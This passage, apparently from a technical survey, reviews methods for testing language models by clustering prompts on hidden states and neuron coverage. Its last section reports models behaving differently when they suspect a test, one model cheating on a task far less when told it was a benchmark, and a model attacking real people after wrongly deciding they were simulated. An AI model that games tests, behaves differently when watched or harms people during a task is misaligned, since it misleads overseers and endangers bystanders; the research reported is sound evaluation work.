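Huang and colleagues tested AcTracer on Llama 2, Code Llama, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4, using eight tasks that cover trivia, exam questions, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. Code Llama did only the two programming tasks, Llama 2 did the other six, and the remaining models did all eight, which makes 32 combinations of model and task. For each combination, the researchers graded between 5% and 50% of the dataset, compared the estimate with the score on the full dataset, and took the median relative error of ten runs.

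AcTracer had the lowest error in 26 of the 32 combinations. The table compares it with two of the five other methods, on some combinations where it did best and some where it didn't. One of these methods groups prompts by the model's confidence and samples from each group. The other clusters the text of the replies, using vectors from an embedding model. The errors are averages over all the sample sizes, calculated from the published areas under the error curves.

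| Model and task | AcTracer | Confidence groups | Reply-text clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.6% | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3, search questions (NQ-open) | 3.5% | 5.6% | 13.2% |
| Code Llama, programming (HumanEval) | 6.7% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Llama 2, truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 5.2% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5, programming (HumanEval) | 12.6% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| Phi-4, search questions (NQ-open) | 2.8% | 3.4% | 1.5% |

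Three of the six losses were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The researchers graded the replies for truthfulness and informativeness. They suggest that PCA may keep information about these properties in some models but not in others, or that the models' confidence may not match how truthful or informative their replies are. Hidden states may also fail to reveal a misconception that the model repeats without uncertainty, the problem Kazei described.

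AcTracer beat the reply-text clusters in 28 of the 32 combinations. This is the study's closest test of hidden states against text, but the two methods also choose and weight their samples differently. Huang and colleagues adapted the text method from a method for picking the best of several models. On TriviaQA, the text method's error was 8 to 12 times that of the confidence groups for every model. A gap that large probably has more to do with how the method samples than with the replies' text. None of the methods compared with AcTracer clustered the text of the prompts, which would have been the natural text baseline.

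AcTracer beat the confidence groups in 28 combinations too, but in the median case its error was only about 16% lower. Forming confidence groups is much faster, and Huang and colleagues recommend it when computing power is scarce.

The published comparison doesn't include plain random sampling. A rough calculation suggests that AcTracer's advantage over it may be small on some datasets. On the 3,852 exam questions in AGIEval, random sampling would have a median error of about 1.7% for a model that scores 60% and 3.1% for one that scores 30%, averaged over the same range of sample sizes. AcTracer's error was between 1.8% and 2.3%, depending on the model. Without the models' scores, we can't tell from these figures how much grading AcTracer saved.

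### How much of the gain comes from the clusters

Huang and colleagues also tested AcTracer with parts removed or changed. The error rose most when they fixed the number of clusters at 8 instead of searching for it, by an average of 33% to 128% depending on the model. With 8 clusters, AcTracer had a lower error than the confidence groups in only 14 of the 32 combinations, so clustering by hidden states isn't enough by itself to beat a simpler method.

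Part of this effect may come from small samples. AcTracer begins with two grades per cluster, so 8 clusters need 16 grades. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a 5% sample contains only 8. The error on HumanEval roughly doubled or tripled for every model tested on it, a larger increase than on most other datasets.

Choosing clusters at random instead of by priority made the estimates worse in 26 of 32 combinations, usually by a moderate amount. This agrees with the example above, where the unequal division added little. Choosing replies at random within each cluster, without matching confidence, sometimes had a much larger effect, raising the error from 0.9% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5 on truthfulness. The model's confidence is part of its output, so the accuracy AcTracer gains by matching confidence doesn't come from the clusters.

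Comparing layers gives the most direct evidence that the hidden states matter, because it changes only the vectors. Using the last layer instead of a middle one raised the error by an average of 21.7%. If the clusters were no better than arbitrary groups, the choice of layer should make no consistent difference. But the last layer did better in 9 of the 32 combinations, so testers should compare layers on their own data where they can.

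Some of these results are doubtful because the same numbers appear in two places. Phi-4's results without confidence matching are identical to its results with the last layer. Seven of Llama 3's eight results without confidence matching equal those of Llama 2 and Code Llama without the priority rule. At least one set in each pair is probably a copying error.

The researchers also did not replace the hidden states with prompt embeddings or random vectors while keeping everything else the same. That experiment would show directly how much the hidden states contribute.

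### Accurate averages can miss rare failures

AcTracer estimates a model's average performance, and its design makes it poorly suited to finding rare failures. It uses balanced k-means, which makes every cluster the same size, so a few failing prompts can't form a cluster of their own. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts cause a failure and AcTracer forms 10 clusters of 100. Even if all 10 failing prompts are in one cluster, they make up only 10% of it. Three tests per cluster would then find a failure about 27% of the time, compared with 26% for 30 random tests.

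The priority rule is also poorly suited to finding failures. It favors clusters with varied outcomes, so a cluster where half the replies fail gets more tests than an equally large one where 90% fail. This is right for estimating an average, since scores vary less in the second cluster. But a tester looking for failures would find more by testing the second cluster more densely.

One could easily change the rule to use the failure rate so far instead of the standard deviation, and use ordinary k-means so that small clusters can form. Huang and colleagues didn't test this version. They found that very uneven clusters can make the estimates worse, so the same clusters may not work well for both estimation and finding failures.

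### Counting activated neurons

Neuron coverage predates AcTracer by several years and doesn't divide inputs into clusters. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's code that a test suite runs. Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same code. In most of the systems tested, one random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

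A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t that the tester chooses. The coverage of a test suite is

coverage = neurons that exceed t for at least one input / all neurons

For example, if a network has four neurons, and one input activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates 2 and 3, the two inputs cover 75% of the neurons. An input that activates neurons 1 and 3 would add no coverage, even though no earlier input activated those two together. An input that activates neuron 4 would raise coverage to 100%.

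Each neuron separates the inputs that activate it from those that don't, and full coverage requires at least one test from each neuron's group of activating inputs. These groups overlap, so they aren't equivalence classes. There is also no reason to expect all the inputs that activate a neuron to pass or fail together.

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, altered inputs to raise neuron coverage and to make similar networks give different outputs. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks for tasks such as driving and malware detection. One driving network steered correctly when shown a photo of a road but turned toward the guardrail when shown a slightly darker copy. Because the tool looked for differing outputs as well as higher coverage, these errors don't show that raising coverage alone finds faults.

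### Early doubts about coverage

Later researchers found that high coverage was easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and notes that unusual behavior can still appear after that. A tester who stopped at full coverage might therefore run only a few dozen tests.

High coverage didn't indicate a reliable network either. In image classifiers, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and a score for resistance to small input changes.

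In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues tested whether inputs that raise coverage are more useful than inputs that don't. They generated both kinds for nine image classifiers and retrained the networks with them. Which kind they used made no significant difference to the networks' quality. Methods that searched for errors using the network's gradients also found more errors than methods guided by coverage.

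Researchers have since proposed many other versions of the measure. One of them, neural coverage (NLC), avoids thresholds by measuring how much the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the first two inputs.

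NLC deals with this by ignoring any input that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the method keeps all four inputs and the score is 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, it drops the other two and the score is 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

### Coverage in language models

Most of this work used image classifiers, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, applied seven coverage criteria to transformer language models. They included the original definition, two versions of NLC, and criteria that divide each neuron's range into sections, count neurons whose values fall outside their training range, or are based on causal links between layers. The paper lists more models, but its main comparisons cover only BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.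 BERT and T5 are much smaller and older than the models in most of the research on hidden states.

The researchers first tested whether coverage responds to errors. They made slightly altered copies of 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. Some changes, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made the model give a wrong answer, while others, such as "Htow" for "How", left its answer unchanged. Adding either kind of copy usually raised coverage, but the error-causing copies raised it by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones. For example, in the models that only generate text, the share of neurons outside their usual range rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing copies and 21.6 points with the harmless ones.

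Several of these small differences were statistically significant, so coverage seems to respond slightly to errors. But a tester who saw coverage rise by 22 points couldn't tell whether the new inputs had caused thousands of errors or none.

Coverage measured diversity much better. The researchers compared the original texts with suites they made by repeatedly altering a small subset of them. They expected the original suite to have the highest coverage, followed by a large suite of altered texts and then a smaller one. This order held in 26 of 33 configurations (11 versions of the criteria on three models). In another test, they expected 5,000 texts from two categories to have the highest coverage, followed by 5,000 from one category and then 2,500 from that same category. This order held in 30 of the 33 configurations.

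These tests were fairly easy to pass, however. For most of the criteria, adding texts can never lower coverage, so a suite of 5,000 texts always scores at least as high as any 2,500 of them. The differences in diversity were also so large that counting distinct words or categories might have revealed them just as well, but Ren and colleagues didn't include such a text baseline. Kim and colleagues object more generally to treating diversity as the standard for coverage, since a more diverse suite doesn't necessarily cover more of a network.

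Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide how they created new tests. They made 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals, and kept altering those that raised coverage. The table shows how many of the 10,000 made the model answer incorrectly.

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors | Gain over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | |
| Original neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
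| Neurons above their usual range | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| Neurons above or below their usual range | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| All three criteria | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but the detailed results support the abstract's figure of 4.56. The share of texts that caused errors rose by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%, which means 29% more error-causing texts. The gain from the original neuron coverage is too small to distinguish from chance, since two random samples of 10,000 texts would typically differ by about 0.5 points.

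Measuring coverage also takes time, about 265 seconds for all three criteria on the classification tasks. The study doesn't report how long random changes took. A tester might have found as many errors by making random changes for longer.

### Ordinary and adversarial prompts

An earlier study of chat and text-generation models found a much stronger signal. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the coverage of 1,500 ordinary prompts in four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters, then added 500 others. Besides neuron coverage, it tested a criterion that combines coverage and clustering by grouping a layer's outputs by distance and counting the groups. The table shows the average increase in each criterion, measured in the attention steps at the last token of the prompt.

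| Added prompts | Neuron coverage | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary prompts | 3.2% | 24.1% |
| Plainly worded harmful requests | 6.2% | 23.3% |
| Adversarial prompts | 15.2% | 45.9% |

Neuron coverage treated most paraphrases as repeats, as a tester would want. The number of groups rose about as much for paraphrases as for harmful requests, which suggests the distance threshold was too strict to group paraphrases together. Zhou and colleagues instead ran k-means on the hidden states of Llama 2, and paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the originals at all four depths they show.

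They also trained a small classifier to separate ordinary from adversarial prompts, using only the number of activated neurons in each layer. Its average accuracy was 93.61% across three models, including on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen in training. A detector that compared hidden states with cluster centers averaged only 45% to 77%, depending on the model. On Llama 2, it flagged all 817 ordinary questions from an unfamiliar dataset as adversarial.

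These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Ren and colleagues. The adversarial prompts often had unusual formats, whereas the error-causing texts in the later study differed from the harmless ones by only a few letters. Coverage may mainly reflect how unfamiliar a text is, whether or not the text causes a failure. Researchers could test this by adding harmless prompts in the same unusual formats. They should also compare the classifier with a baseline that uses only the text.

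Zhou and colleagues also suggest using coverage to remove redundant tests. They discarded a prompt if it raised coverage by less than paraphrases did on average. This rule discarded 73% to 92% of paraphrases and kept 78% to 98% of adversarial prompts, depending on the model. But Cao and colleagues found large differences between wordings, which suggests that a paraphrase can get a much worse reply even if it activates few new neurons. A tester who discards such paraphrases may remove the only wording that makes a request fail.

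## Keeping the classes valid: requirements, model updates and access

When testers group prompts by a model's hidden states, the classes come from the same model they are testing, so the classes miss any hazard that the hidden states don't represent. The classes also apply to only one version of one model, and testers need access to its internals to build them. They may be valid only for prompts that look like tests.

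### Classes that inherit the model's blind spots

Suppose a small model has never learned that bleach and ammonia react to form a toxic gas. If a user asks how much ammonia to add to bleach for cleaning a bathtub, the model's hidden state will probably fall in the same cluster as those for other cleaning questions. A tester who tries one prompt from that cluster, such as a question about vinegar, sees a good answer and passes the whole class, including the ammonia question.

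Something like this happens with real models. Karne's results for Gemma-4-31B and Ivanova's for Qwen2.5-14B in Tajik suggest that the harmful requests a model answers often have hidden states that are hard to tell from those of harmless requests. The classes are therefore least reliable for identifying harmful requests where the model is most likely to answer them.

The grouping still predicts behavior, because a model that doesn't represent the hazard will answer the bathtub question much as it answers the one about vinegar. The tester's mistake was to count the good answer about vinegar as a pass for both. Whether the model should answer depends on the specification, so the tester can't determine that from the model's hidden states.

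### Crossing the classes with the requirements

This suggests keeping two sets of classes and comparing them. The following is reasoning, not an established method. Suppose a specification requires a model to refuse 200 of 1,000 prompts and answer the other 800. The tester also sorts the prompts by their hidden states into two representation classes, one around prompts the model is known to refuse and one around prompts it is known to answer.

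| Requirement class | Representation class around refused prompts | Representation class around answered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Must refuse | 170 | 30 |
| Must answer | 20 | 780 |

If the model treats all members of a representation class alike, it will wrongly answer the 30 prompts at the top right and wrongly refuse the 20 at the bottom left. A tester who picked at random from the prompts that the model must refuse would find one of the 30 only 15% of the time, and one who picked at random from the class around answered prompts would do so less than 4% of the time. A tester who uses both groupings can select the 30 directly, by taking the prompts in that class that the model must refuse.

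The underlying point is that no single policy suits a class with both requirements in it. If the class has a prompts that the model must refuse and b that it must answer, and the model refuses each with the same probability r, then

expected failures = a × (1 − r) + b × r

This is a straight line from a, when the model answers everything, to b, when it refuses everything, so it never drops below the smaller of the two. If those values are 30 and 780, the tester can expect at least 30 failures whatever r is, and can work this out before the model writes any replies.

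The weakest assumption is that the model treats all members of a class alike. Maskey and colleagues found wrongly refused prompts inside task clusters, surrounded by prompts that the model answered, so a model may well distinguish between members of one cluster. A class whose members have different requirements is a good place to look for failures, but the tester has to run the tests to know whether there are any. The model can also fail on a class with only one requirement. If a cluster contains only harmful requests in Tajik, nothing in the table looks odd, yet the model may answer them all.

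The requirement labels should come from people or from a different model. If the model under test labels the prompts, those whose hazards it misses go into the "must answer" row, where answering them counts as a success. Labeling every prompt takes a lot of work, but labeling only a few from each cluster can easily miss a small minority. If the model must refuse 5 of the 100 prompts in a cluster, a random sample of 10 contains none of them about 58% of the time.

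### Describing a cluster to an auditor

An auditor can check the class "whole numbers from 18 to 65" without seeing the program. A k-means cluster is described only by its center, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The auditor can't tell from these numbers which requirement the class is supposed to cover, or whether the classes leave out a kind of prompt that the specification mentions. To decide whether a new prompt belongs to the class, the auditor also needs the same model version, template, layer and token position that were used to form the clusters.

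One remedy is to read some of a class's members, though this may not be enough. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the hidden states of 2,048 web texts at the last token. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest neighbors of a text about ice climbing included a political story, a report from a Swedish court and a quiz about a baking show. The texts look unrelated, except that many of them end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30, the climbing text had ten entirely different neighbors, and the researchers found no superficial feature they shared.

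The description therefore needs to be tested too. The tester could draw random members of a cluster, add some from near its border, and write down what they seem to have in common. A second person would then get the description and 100 new prompts, half of them from the cluster, and try to pick out the members. If this person gets about 50 right, which guessing would also achieve, the description doesn't help identify members, even if it sounds sensible.

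Learned directions are easier to document. An auditor can inspect the two sets of labeled prompts that produced the direction, the cutoffs, and a few example prompts at each score. The labeled prompts are better evidence of what the direction measures than its name is, since a direction called "harmfulness" may partly measure how explicitly people word their requests.

### What happens to the classes when the model changes

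Developers train a model in stages and often revise it after release, so classes defined on one version may not fit the next. Reblitz-Richardson followed the moral subspace of OLMo-3-7B, the space spanned by three directions he computed from moral and neutral texts, through 25 stages of training. He compared it with the subspace at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. The cosine between the two rose from 0.869 early on to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example replies, then lowered it to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees, and it stayed near that value through the later stages.

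This matters most to testers who store directions and cutoffs. Suppose a prompt has 10 units of moral content along the old direction. After the rotation, it scores only 7.6 on that direction, which could move it across a cutoff. A prompt with no moral content but 10 units of whatever rotated into its place could score as much as 6.5. The model still has the information, since a probe could identify moral content with 100% accuracy at every stage. If all the hidden states turned together, the stored numbers would be wrong, but the distances between prompts would stay the same and a fresh clustering would give the old classes back.

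The refusal direction changed far more. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction in the pretrained model from the same contrast, and its cosine with the finished model's refusal direction was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Noise can't explain this, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. We could therefore learn almost nothing about a chat model from refusal classes drawn on the pretrained model it was built from. The finished model's refusal direction also lies where the hidden states vary little, so PCA might discard it.

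*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar pattern for an unrelated property, whether a prompt looks like a test. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models, the direction for this property had cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 between the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions. Among the later versions, the cosine was at least 0.998. In this model family, at least, a tester can probably reuse directions from one late training stage to the next, but not across supervised fine-tuning.

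Fine-tuning a finished chat model may disturb the classes much less. Zhao and colleagues retrained chat models to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal signal of harmfulness stayed largely unchanged, which helps a detector such as Latent Guard. The prompts stayed in the same harmfulness classes even though the models' responses to them reversed. When classes are stable after an update, testers don't have to regroup the prompts, but they still need to rerun the tests on the new model.

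The effect of a model update can also depend on the layer. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. Web texts had similar neighbors in both versions at every layer, but for prompts that contained instructions, the neighbors differed much more in the later layers. A tester who checks for changes using only ordinary web text would miss this difference.

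### Measuring the change with the Rand index

To find out whether an update has changed the classes, a tester can run the same prompts through both versions, cluster each set of hidden states, and compare the two partitions. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 3 in one version may correspond to cluster 8 in the other. The Rand index avoids this problem by looking at pairs of prompts:

Rand index = pairs that both partitions treat the same way / all pairs

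Two partitions agree on a pair of prompts if both place the two prompts in the same class or both place them in different classes. For example, the old version might group four prompts as {a, b} and {c, d}, and the new version might group them as {a, c} and {b, d}.

| Pair | Before the update | After the update | Same treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Together | Apart | No |
| a and c | Apart | Together | No |
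| a and d | Apart | Apart | Yes |
| b and c | Apart | Apart | Yes |
| b and d | Apart | Together | No |
| c and d | Together | Apart | No |

The partitions agree on two of the six pairs, so the index is 1/3. An index of 1 would mean the classes hadn't changed.

The raw index is flattering when there are many classes, because most pairs are apart in any partition. With 20 classes of equal size, two unrelated partitions both put a given pair together with probability of about 0.05² and both split it with probability of about 0.95². The expected index is therefore about 0.905. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

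adjusted index = (index − expected index) / (1 − expected index)

The adjusted Rand index is 0 on average for unrelated partitions and 1 for identical ones. In the example with four prompts, the unadjusted index is 1/3 and its expected value for two random pairings is 5/9. The adjusted index is therefore (1/3 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9), or −0.5, which is worse than chance.

The tester also needs to know how much the classes vary without any update. K-means can give different clusters when it starts from different centers. If two runs on the old version have an adjusted index of 0.8, then an index of 0.78 between the old and new versions is no sign that the update changed the classes.

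### When the hidden states are out of reach

Many of the strongest models are closed, so outsiders can send prompts and read replies but can't see the hidden states. A tester could instead group the prompts by an open-weight model's hidden states, then try a few prompts from each class on the closed model. This would work if different models represented prompts in much the same way.

Wolfram and Schein provide some support for the idea. They compared 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by finding each web text's ten nearest neighbors at every layer. For the text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of the 10 neighbors. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma, near the ends of the networks, shared 6. Neighbors chosen at random would overlap by about 0.05 on average, out of 10. For every pair of models, neighbors matched better between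 layers at similar relative depths than between other layers.

However, the agreement depends on the kind of text. When one model read English book passages and the other read the German translations, the neighbors matched only weakly. With random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation, the early and late layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters, and the middle layers of different models disagreed. Some adversarial prompts contain similar strings, so a substitute model may group them differently from the model being tested.

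Similar neighbors in two models don't imply similar behavior either. Qwen2.5-7B refused far fewer harmful requests in Swahili than Gemma-2-9B did, so classes built from one model could badly mispredict the other's behavior. And the neighbors that both models had at the earlier depths shared a line about Twitter, which a simple word search would have found.

For a closed model, the substitute's hidden states are just another feature of the prompt's text, like the output of a separate embedding model, so they lose the main attraction of hidden states. A tester should compare classes built from the substitute with classes built from an embedding model by measuring how much of the variance in outcomes each set explains on the closed model's own replies, which requires no access to its internals. Alternatively, the developer could run the clustering and give an auditor only the class numbers,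 but the auditor would then have to trust the developer about which model and layer the numbers came from.

### When the model recognizes the test

Equivalence partitioning also assumes that a test prompt represents the same request in real use. This is doubtful for newer models, which often notice signs of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The finding comes from the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about that work.

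There is some evidence that models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than only considering it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate dropped to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only dropped from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

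According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's own audits examined the model's internals and linked signs of test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema adds that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

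The results for open-weight models are less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests with different framings. The table shows the average compliance rate for three of these framings.

| Framing of the request | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

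Both framings, in the second and third rows, made the models more cautious by nearly the same amount. Those rows should differ a lot if models simply behaved more cautiously during tests. Presenting a request as hypothetical had the opposite effect in some models and raised compliance by 30.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B. Context can therefore change the outcome of the same request, whether or not the model has classified the situation as a test.

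Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it represents the prompt as a test and 80% when it doesn't. If it represents 90% of test prompts but only 10% of real ones as tests, testers will measure a refusal rate of 93.5%, while the rate in use is 81.5%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't remove the 12-point gap. The test prompts and the real ones belong to different equivalence classes, although they contain the same requests.

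Hidden states might reveal such a split. Heidari and colleagues computed a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, this direction separated real users' prompts from those of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models seldom mentioned a test in their replies, and the score along this direction barely predicted when they would, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer, about the same as for random directions. A tester who only reads the replies could therefore miss the signal.

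Some of that signal may be formatting, since benchmark questions tend to be neater and more self-contained than real prompts. Nayan and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones, then repeated the test with prompts in which format and purpose varied independently. AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.491 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.676 to 0.508 for Gemma-2-9B, so both had apparently relied on format. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) guards against this by comparing its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens, which is a sensible minimum check for any probe of this kind.

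A tester with access to real prompts could cluster them together with the test prompts. If a cluster contains only test prompts, its results may not carry over to real use, even if only formatting sets those prompts apart. The tester could then rewrite them in the style of real prompts and check whether the cluster and the reply both change. Without real prompts, the tester can't tell which clusters have this problem.

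Models also make the opposite mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
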